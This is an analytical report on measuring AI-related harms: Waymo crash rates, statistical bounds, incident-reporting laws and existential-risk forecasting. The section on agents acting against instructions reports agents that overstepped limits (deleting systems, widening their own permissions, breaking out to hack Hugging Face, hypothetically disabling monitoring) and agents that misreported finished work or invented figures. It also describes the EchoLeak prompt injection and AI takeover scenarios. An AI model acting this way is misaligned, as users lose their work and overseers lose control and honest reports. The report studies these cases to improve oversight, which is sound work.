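Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio leaving out each data series and each pair of series in turn, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions. The result therefore doesn't depend on one odd data source, but the data themselves are a problem, because an account ban may have prevented a harm and a company that looks harder for misuse will find more of it. The size of the fall also depends heavily on the denominator. Database entries per dollar of business spending fell by 91% over the two years. OpenAI's moderation actions per ChatGPT message, the only ratio that takes both numbers from the same company, fell by just 12.5%, though over a single year. Trout and colleagues describe their conclusion as "directional but not definitive", which seems right.

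### How crash reports become rates

Robotaxi crashes are much better recorded, and miles driven are an obvious measure of exposure. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that crashes involving Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, tripled in Los Angeles as its fleet grew, while crashes per mile fell.

The crash counts come from a federal order. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes that happen while an automated driving system is in use or within 30 seconds of its use. The order covers crashes in which someone is killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist is hit, an airbag deploys, a vehicle needs towing, or property damage reaches a set amount.

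Robotaxi crashes are the only other case that Mengesha and colleagues could classify. They counted 537 reports in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, and estimated that automated vehicles drove 57 million miles in the first year and 187 million in the second. The rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 reports per million miles, and their classifier gave "mitigating" a weight of 91%.

Even here, the denominator involved guesswork. Total mileage for 2025 is an estimate, scaled up from Waymo's mileage using the average of two figures for its share of the industry, 49% and 68%. The lower share alone would give about 4.4 reports per million miles in 2025, and the higher one about 7.5, both below the 2024 rate.

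A change in the reporting rules is harder to dismiss. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, explains that until an amendment took effect in 2025, companies had to report even a car that scraped its underside on the way into a parking lot. The amendment raised the damage threshold for reporting, so some of the apparent improvement between 2024 and 2025 may come from scrapes that companies no longer had to report. Mengesha and colleagues allowed for an error of only about 10% in the crash counts. Injury crashes give a more reliable trend because companies had to report them both before and after the change.

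Raw reports are also hard to compare fairly with those from human drivers, who need to report only crashes that cause an injury or damage above a threshold, typically $1,000, and often don't report even those. IIHS researchers therefore cleaned the reports for 2021 to 2024. They removed hundreds of duplicates, along with events that happened off public roads, happened while the automation was off, or weren't real crashes. Of the 736 crashes left, they judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% to the police, and kept only those.

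Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same four cities, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower, and its injury crash rate was 81% lower.

The other companies' cars had 70 crashes that met the same standard, but IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for them because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. The order requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven. IIHS considers the current reporting system too weak to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. The US government is working on new safety requirements for these cars, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

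### Waymo and human drivers

Waymo publishes its own comparison, most recently covering 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It counts crashes regardless of fault, and an injury to anyone in the crash counts, whether or not they were in the Waymo.

The human crash rates come from police records and mileage estimates for the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each county where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes. It also raises the human injury rate, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

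The human and robotaxi rates also have to use the same unit, so Waymo's comparison counts crashed vehicles on both sides. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has crashed at the same rate as each of them. Counting crashes for humans but crashed vehicles for Waymo would make Waymo look almost twice as bad as it is, because the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles.

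| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The last row represents about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. With so few events, chance matters. The exact Poisson method, which Waymo uses for its crash rates, gives a 95% interval of 0.6 to 8.8 for a count of 3. Compared with 58 expected crashes, that is a reduction of 85% to 99%. For all injuries, with about 183 crashes against 1,024 expected, the same calculation gives a reduction of 79% to 85%.

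These intervals account only for chance, not for uncertainty in the correction for unreported human crashes. Without the correction, the size of Waymo's advantage would change, but its injury rate would still be 74% lower than the human rate of about 2.6 per million miles.

The choice of human benchmark has a larger effect on the results for individual cities. In San Francisco, Waymo finds 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, its best result among the three cities where it has driven most. IIHS finds 35% fewer police-reportable crashes there, the worst result of the same three. The studies cover different years and types of crash, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the IIHS result may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as reportable. Waymo's injury rate is similar in San Francisco (0.67) and Phoenix (0.56), but it estimates the human rate at 6.71 in San Francisco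 and 1.95 in Phoenix. Most of the difference between the two cities' results therefore comes from the human benchmark.

### Objections to the comparison

Streetsblog USA objects that the average human driver is too low a standard. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and a careful driver may reasonably want to know whether a Waymo is safer than they are. Nobody can calculate the crash rate for careful drivers, because nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. The nearest substitute is a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, which compared insurance claims for Waymo with those for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those cars, and 92% fewer than human-driven cars in general. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the gap, but the study did not separate out careful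 drivers.

The results also apply only to the conditions in which Waymo has driven. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars stay on city roads the company has mapped in advance. The comparison excludes freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. It also combines data from several years of software versions, so a new version could be worse than the average for some time before the total showed it.

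Another objection is that empty cars lower Waymo's injury rate because they have nobody inside to injure. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes show the same 82% reduction. Empty miles also mean that a robotaxi trip can involve more driving than the trip it replaces, but at an 82% lower injury rate, the robotaxi would have to drive more than five times as far to cause as many injury crashes.

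### How many miles a claim about deaths would need

Waymo makes no separate claim about deaths because it has not driven far enough. If human drivers are involved in roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, they would be expected to have 2.7 over Waymo's 271 million miles. Even if Waymo had been in none, a 95% interval for its rate would still include the human rate. Waymo would need to drive about 370 million miles without a fatal crash for the interval to exclude it.

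A realistic test has to allow for some fatal crashes, including those that other drivers cause. If Waymo's true fatal crash rate were 80% lower than the human rate, Waymo would need to drive about 720 million miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating a difference. If its rate were only 20% lower, it would need about 18 billion miles. These distances would halve if the human rate were twice as high. Quartz reported that Waymo had driven just over 220 million miles by the end of March 2026, so it drove about 50 million in the first three months of that year. At that pace, it would pass 720 million in 2028.

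In the meantime, Waymo relies partly on simulation. It reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about known kinds of fatal crash, but it cannot reveal a new kind that only a robotaxi would cause.

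### Bounding what nobody reported

If surveys have measured how often victims complain, an analyst can estimate the number of victims from the number of complaints. Mengesha and colleagues cite research in which only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation. That implies about 20 victims for each complaint. "Pig butchering" scams, in which criminals win a victim's trust before proposing a cryptocurrency investment, led to about 42,000 complaints in 2024 and 62,000 in 2025. There might then have been around 850,000 victims in 2024 and 1.24 million in 2025. But the surveys date from 2005 to 2017, and multiplying both years' complaints by 20 cannot establish that the number of victims grew. If the share of victims who complained had risen from 4.8% to 7.1% between the two years, the number of victims would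 not have grown.

Without such a survey, one can still calculate how much underreporting would overturn a result. Waymo reported 183 injury crashes, and would have had to leave out about 841 more to match the human injury rate. That is hard to believe, since other drivers, injured people and the police would know about many of them. The fall in the index by Trout and colleagues would disappear if the share of incidents that reach its sources had dropped to a fifth of its 2023 level. That would also be a large change, but it is easier to believe, because journalists may stop covering AI failures as they become routine.

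*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) proposes two more formal methods. One, from the economist Charles Manski, calculates the lowest and highest possible values without assuming that missing data resemble the recorded data. Take the earlier finding that 59% of recorded AI incidents involving children came from how people deployed or governed a system. Suppose that half of all such incidents went unrecorded. If none of the missing ones had that cause, the true share would be 29.5%. If all of them did, it would be 79.5%. The record can't support a narrower range without more information about the missing cases.

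The other method, the E-value, tests a different worry, which is that some unmeasured difference between two groups explains the gap between their rates. For a risk ratio $RR$ above 1, it is

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR \times (RR - 1)}$$

Human drivers' injury-crash rate is 5.6 times Waymo's, which gives an E-value of about 10.7. Waymo does not adjust for time of day, which could explain some of the gap because crash rates are higher late at night. To explain the whole gap, night driving would have to be almost 11 times as dangerous as day driving and almost 11 times as common among human drivers as among Waymo's cars, assuming the two ratios are equal.

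## Reports of AI agents acting against instructions, and the laws that require reports

Waymo's cars have had a few serious crashes, but there are no cases of the largest harms that people fear from AI, such as a system escaping human control and killing many people. In a growing number of minor episodes, however, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself using tools such as a web browser) has done something its user had forbidden. How much we can learn about a catastrophe from these episodes depends on how well anyone can establish what the agents did, and on whether a catastrophe would happen in the same way.

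### Collecting cases from social media

Researchers use "scheming" to mean that an AI system covertly pursues goals its developer or user did not intend. Most evidence for it comes from experiments. Critics object that some experiments push the model towards bad behaviour, and that a model may act differently if it detects that it is being tested. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for cases in ordinary use instead.

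The researchers searched X, formerly Twitter, for posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026 that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included either an image or a link to a shared chat. They found 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model, told to keep anything doubtful, removed 94.6% of them. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence, and 895 scored at least 5. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

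The study calls these incidents "scheming-related", a broader category than scheming that includes an agent openly ignoring an instruction. A score of 5 requires a transcript or screenshot in which misaligned or covert behaviour is a more plausible explanation than ordinary error. The evidence may still be partial, the behaviour minor or the source somewhat doubtful. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. A threshold of 6 would have reduced the total to 182, and a threshold of 7 would have reduced it to 30.

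Two experts rated 52 posts by hand to check the scoring. Their agreement with each other was 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and Opus 4.6 scored a respectable 0.77 against their consensus, the best of nine models. But only about one in 200 of the posts that Opus scored reached the threshold. If it wrongly passed just 0.2% of the unsuitable posts, about 365 of the 895 that reached the threshold would be false alarms, and a test of 52 posts is far too small to detect such an error rate.

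The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of only 1.7, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction by 1.3. So the increase is not just a result of more people complaining about AI. But neither comparison accounts for how much people used AI, and companies and open-source developers released ten new models and agent frameworks during the five months. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that their method can't measure use. They list wider use, more capable models, changes in reporting and a greater tendency to misbehave as possible explanations.

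### What a user's post can establish

In the posts, agents ignored repeated commands to stop, gave themselves wider permissions, and claimed to have finished work they had not done. In the highest-scoring case, a volunteer who maintains a widely used software library rejected an agent's code, and the agent published a blog post attacking him. The evidence for this case is unusually good because the volunteer wrote his own account and the agent's owner later released its instructions, which had not asked for anything like this.

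Most cases rest on much less evidence. People can fake screenshots, and a genuine one may leave out an earlier instruction that explains the behaviour. Links to shared chats are more reliable because the AI company hosts the conversation, but they rarely capture agents that work outside a chat window. Some cases also depend on what the agent said afterwards. One agent told its user that it had invented performance figures "to sound authoritative". The invented figures are good evidence of a false report, but the explanation is weaker evidence of the motive, because the model could have made it up when asked for one. The reasoning that a model writes out before acting has a similar weakness, because it does not always match the process that produced the action.

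Some of the incidents did real damage. One agent deleted the systems behind a website, including two and a half years of student work, and another reportedly caused a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that misunderstood instructions could explain these more serious cases better than scheming does. The posts are therefore good evidence that agents in ordinary use sometimes break explicit instructions and give false accounts of their work, but they are poor evidence of why agents do this and don't show how often it happens. The posts also add cases that news-based records miss, since the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the 698 incidents.

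### The argument from precursors

Safety engineers have long treated small accidents as warnings of large ones. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every workplace accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. If these accidents share causes, a factory can learn from the minor ones before someone is badly hurt. Shaffer Shane and colleagues make the same argument about AI agents, and compare their method to the reporting of near misses in aviation.

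How much harm an agent does depends on what it controls as well as on its tendency to break rules. An agent that works around a block on deleting files may destroy somebody's photographs, while an agent with the same tendency that helps run a power grid could cut off a city's electricity. As companies and governments give agents more to control, the harm can grow even if the agents behave no worse than before.

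But small accidents help predict only large ones that happen in a similar way. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. The refinery's injury rate had been low, and the US Chemical Safety Board concluded that this had misled BP, because the measures that prevent falls and cuts don't prevent explosions. A catastrophe involving AI could also be very different from the incidents reported on X. If a terrorist used a chatbot's advice to make a biological weapon, the chatbot would have followed its user's instructions, so a record of coding agents disobeying theirs would have given no warning.

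A catastrophe might also have no visible precursors, and some writers argue that nobody would recognise a warning in time even if there were one. The sample of 698 incidents includes only those that somebody noticed, so it would omit any agent that successfully deceived its user. A fall in the number of posts would therefore be hard to interpret, since the danger could be growing while agents became better at concealment.

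To cause a disaster by escaping control, an agent would have to disregard a restriction, conceal this for long enough, and have access to something dangerous. The posts are direct evidence that agents disregard restrictions. They are weak evidence that agents can conceal this for long enough, because the concealment they record failed, and they contain almost nothing about such access. Nobody can calculate the probability of a catastrophe from the posts, but they are evidence against the view that agents break rules only in contrived experiments.

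### How much a clean record rules out

The absence of a catastrophe is evidence too, and there is a simple way to measure its strength. Suppose that each of $n$ independent trials has the same probability $p$ of a catastrophe. The chance of getting through all of them without one is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

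The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without an event, the upper bound is 0.3%. The true probability could be anywhere below that, including zero, so the bound is not an estimate of it. The earlier calculation for Waymo's fatal crashes used a two-sided interval, which replaces the 3 with about 3.7.

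For AI, each year could count as a trial. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so chatbots have been widely used for four years without a catastrophe. The approximation fails with so few trials, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 53% on the yearly probability of a catastrophe, and hardly anyone had proposed a probability higher than that.

One could instead treat each task as a trial. Suppose, with an invented number, that agents have completed a billion tasks without a catastrophe. The bound is then 3 in a billion per task. If the risk were that high, another billion tasks next year would produce three catastrophes on average, and ten billion would produce 30. A record without catastrophes therefore offers little reassurance when use is growing quickly.

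Even this bound assumes that the trials are comparable, and for AI they usually aren't, because both the systems and their tasks keep changing. If the newest model did only 20 million of the billion tasks, the bound for that model is 3 in 20 million, which is 50 times higher. Earlier models' records are still some evidence if the new model resembles them, but nobody has a good way to measure how much. Similarly, a million sessions of editing spreadsheets are little evidence of how an agent will behave the first time it controls a chemical plant.

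The trials are also not independent. Every copy of a model shares the same flaws, so if only a rare situation triggers a flaw, a million tasks without that situation don't test for it. When the situation does arise, many copies may fail together. The rule also assumes that someone would notice each event, which is reasonable for a catastrophe but not for a precursor such as successful deception. If observers detect only half of such events, the bound doubles to about $6/n$.

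### What the law requires companies to report

AI companies can see much more of what their systems do than users on X can, and three laws require some of them to report incidents. The EU's AI Act contains two such requirements. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or education. Article 55 covers general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, if they are powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". The California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) in September 2025. It covers "frontier" models, whose training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely resembles California's law. The governor signed its final form in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

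| | EU, Article 73 | EU, Article 55 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models |
| What counts | Serious harm that has occurred | Serious harm that has occurred | Certain serious harms, and some deception without harm | The same as in California |
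| Deadline | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Who sees the report | National authorities | The EU's AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in urgent cases | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, or another suitable authority in urgent cases |
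| Summary of reports | None required | None required | Yearly from January 2027 | Yearly from January 2028 |

The EU's definition of a "serious incident" includes a single death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A hiring system's illegal rejection of disabled applicants can therefore be a serious incident in the EU, though California's law would not cover it. But Sidhu and colleagues point out that the EU's definition is based mainly on harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses.

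California law defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two require a death or injury, caused either by someone stealing or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or by loss of control over the model. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires no harm and covers a model that uses deception against its developer to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

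Suppose a frontier model used inside its developer's offices disables its monitoring software and falsifies the record, and staff discover this before anyone is harmed. California's law would probably require a report, but the EU's definition would not cover the incident. The Californian clause excludes most of the behaviour that users describe on X. For example, an agent that lies to a customer about finished work has deceived a user, not the developer. The developer also judges first whether the catastrophic risk has materially increased, and it has a commercial reason to decide that it has not.

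OpenAI's agents broke out of their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. A break-in that injures nobody meets the threshold only if it does over $1 billion in damage or falls under the deception clause, so the law can exclude incidents that are serious warnings.

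OpenAI was among those pressing for changes to the law, calling for wider safeguards in August (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom responded to alarm over such incidents by ordering new safety rules (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). His office released next steps in November (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

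### Which duties apply now, and what the public can see

California's reporting duty has applied since January 2026, and Article 55 since August 2025. New York's begins on January 1, 2027. Illinois has also passed a law with reporting duties, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Article 73's status is less clear. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses such as employment and education, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Act's general starting date is still August 2, 2026, except for provisions with their own dates. Article 73 may therefore be formally in force already, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it probably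 has little practical effect before December 2027.

According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the same amendment makes the EU's AI Office the sole supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and the office will receive some of the serious incident reports. That should put more of the evidence about chatbots and agents in one place. But Mengesha and colleagues observe that the Act does not require the authorities to combine or publish the reports they receive.

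California's reports are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services may share them with other parts of government, and it must send the Legislature and the governor an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. In August 2026 the state's reporting page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, had a portal for developers and the public but no reports or summaries. New York also keeps reports confidential, and according to PolicyRisk the state's first yearly summary will come in 2028, so outside researchers cannot yet use material from either state.

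If California's first summary lists no incidents, that will not mean that agents kept to their restrictions in 2026, because the state has already said that the break-in at Hugging Face did not qualify. A company that monitors its models badly will also have less to report, because the 15-day deadline starts only when a developer discovers an incident. Automated monitoring is not enough to prevent this. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38% of the incidents.

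*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, defends California's approach as a way to produce evidence for later laws. Better evidence would make it easier for governments to decide when to act, since acting too early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave people unprotected. But California's law can produce that evidence only if incident reports contain enough to learn from, and *Trust but Verify* includes how to sort incident information among the questions the state still has to settle.

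### Finding out why an agent failed

California requires a report to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. A report with only these details would alert an official to the failure without explaining it.

Suppose an agent deletes a folder after its user told it not to. There are at least three possible explanations. The agent may have thought the instruction referred to a different folder. The software around the model may have shortened a long conversation and dropped the instruction before the model acted. Or the model may have understood the instruction and deleted the folder anyway. A screenshot or news story would look the same in all three cases. But the first calls for clearer instructions or better training, the second calls for fixing the surrounding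 software, and only the third is evidence that the model disregards its user.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what an investigator needs in order to tell such explanations apart:

- Activity logs: everything that went into and came out of the model and the surrounding software, with times. In the example, the logs would show whether the instruction was still there when the agent acted.
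- System details: the exact version of the model, its settings, and a record of recent changes. A fault that began the day after an update points towards the update.
- Tool details: which programs and accounts the agent could use, what permissions it had, and what errors the tools returned.

EchoLeak was a weakness in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that researchers found in 2025. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal private data. Microsoft issued a fix, and the public documents explain what happened. But they don't show whether the assistant mistook the hidden text for a request from its user, or recognised it as an outsider's command and obeyed. Without the logs and the details of Microsoft's defences, outsiders can't judge whether the fix dealt with the cause.

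The logs that would explain a failure may also be gone by the time anyone discovers it. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing. Keeping everything for longer would cost money and put private conversations at risk, so Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage mainly where agents handle sensitive work, such as financial decisions.

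An investigator who has the same model, settings and inputs can run the episode again, which is impossible with a collection of posts alone. If the agent deletes the folder in 30 of 100 repeats, the original event was not a rare accident, and the developer can test whether a fix lowers the rate. If the agent never deletes it in 100 repeats, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3% on the rate in that situation. The repeats supply the denominator that the original report lacked, but a model that detects that the rerun is a test may behave better than it did for the user.

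## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and later forecasting surveys

Investigators can rerun an agent's mistake, but the only numbers available for a catastrophe that hasn't happened are people's judgements. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to collect judgements about threats to humanity's survival more carefully than an ordinary survey would.

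Organisers of forecasting tournaments usually wait for the outcomes and then score the forecasts. That doesn't work for questions about 2100, and they could never reward a correct prediction of human extinction. Before the tournament, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* therefore proposed combining scored short-term questions with experimental methods for the long-term ones.

### How the tournament worked

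The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. The other 80 were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers.

Participants first made their forecasts alone, then joined online teams made up entirely of superforecasters or entirely of experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the organisers then merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and the members argued again and resubmitted their individual forecasts. The teams also wrote up the main arguments on each side.

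For questions about years after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own probability and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Someone who put a risk at 5% but expected the typical superforecaster to say 0.5% would earn points for the accuracy of the second number. The organisers also awarded prizes for well-argued explanations. Hadshar, in an overview written with the Institute, cites some evidence that people who do well at reciprocal scoring also make better short-range forecasts. It is unknown whether they make better long-range ones.

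### What each group predicted

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and counted a fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction. These are the median probabilities that AI would cause each:

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
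| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' medians come from only about 30 people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives a median estimate for extinction from any cause by 2100 of 6% among all the experts and 1% among superforecasters. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

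Participants who thought AI was unlikely to cause human extinction argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, that millions of people live in remote places, and that humans would defend themselves. Others replied that an AI might use engineered diseases, might act early to prevent people from shutting it down, and might need to succeed only once. The superforecasters' estimates fit the first set of arguments. They thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to kill nearly everyone.

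Most of the disagreement between the experts and the superforecasters was about what advanced AI would do once it existed, rather than when it would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the Institute asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that transforms the economy as profoundly. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was then six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

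Neither group's median is a neutral expert consensus. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity. Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of a percentage. An Institute employee commenting below the announcement expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, but the organisers had not tested this.

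Participants also divided hypothetical money and researchers among the dangers. Despite the low probability assigned to AI risk, both groups gave AI the largest share in every case but one.

### Four months of argument

Few participants changed their minds during the discussions, even among the most active and despite payments for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this is puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, because nobody was likely to prove them wrong about 2100. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant years but not for near ones, and they overestimated how worried the others would be.

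The first of these patterns need not be a mistake, because someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it is far more capable should give low numbers for 2024 and high ones for 2100. But that belief doesn't explain why the same people misjudged everyone else's opinion.

The format may also have been poorly suited to persuasion. Participants who commented on the announcement recalled slow written threads, feedback that took more than a week to arrive, and teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. So the tournament is weak evidence that the disagreement would persist after a better discussion.

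Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower risks. Among the AI experts, the top fifth at this task, just five people, gave a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. Superforecasters did better at the task because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a small community and have often discussed forecasts with one another, so their advantage may only reflect how well they knew their colleagues.

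### The first 38 answers

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the scores. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to the outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
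|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying these ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to one, but only if the four outcomes were independent. All four resulted from unexpectedly fast progress in language models, so the evidence is much weaker than that and could be little stronger than a single result at three to one.

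The experts were more optimistic about technology than the superforecasters, which made their climate forecasts less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the experts were again further off.

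Over all 38 questions, these errors nearly cancelled out. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could explain. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose typical score would have been around the tournament's 3rd percentile.

Individual participants' forecasts were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The rules were hard to beat because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. It may have been slightly more accurate than assuming no change, but it didn't beat extending the trend.

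### Accuracy and long-run fears

The Institute then compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk and found that the correlations were all close to zero. These results do not support the claim that accurate forecasters consider AI extinction either likely or unlikely.

Short-term skill may still be relevant to long-term judgement. Even if the comparison included all 169 participants, a measured correlation of zero would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.15 and 0.15. Luck weakens the test further. If, for illustration, skill accounted for only a quarter of the variation in people's scores, luck would halve any correlation between skill and belief, because the correlation shrinks in proportion to the square root of skill's share. A true correlation of 0.3 would then appear as 0.15, which a study of this size could easily miss.

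The score also combines questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. On the AI questions alone, the experts, who were more worried, did better. But choosing a subset after seeing the results makes it easy to find a pattern that supports an existing fear of AI. The AI questions also tested how fast AI would improve, and a person could have predicted the Olympiad result correctly and still believe that people will keep such systems under control.

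More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030. In one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists.

### A panel that answers every month

The tournament's participants made their last forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In June 2025 the Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public new questions each month. Researchers can use the repeated surveys to see whether people change their minds, and can compare the groups' scores because the groups answer the same questions.

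Some of the first forecasts already seem to have greatly underestimated how fast AI would improve. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, 23% of experts and 6% of the public expected AI to master FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. AI's best score had reached 94% by September 2026.

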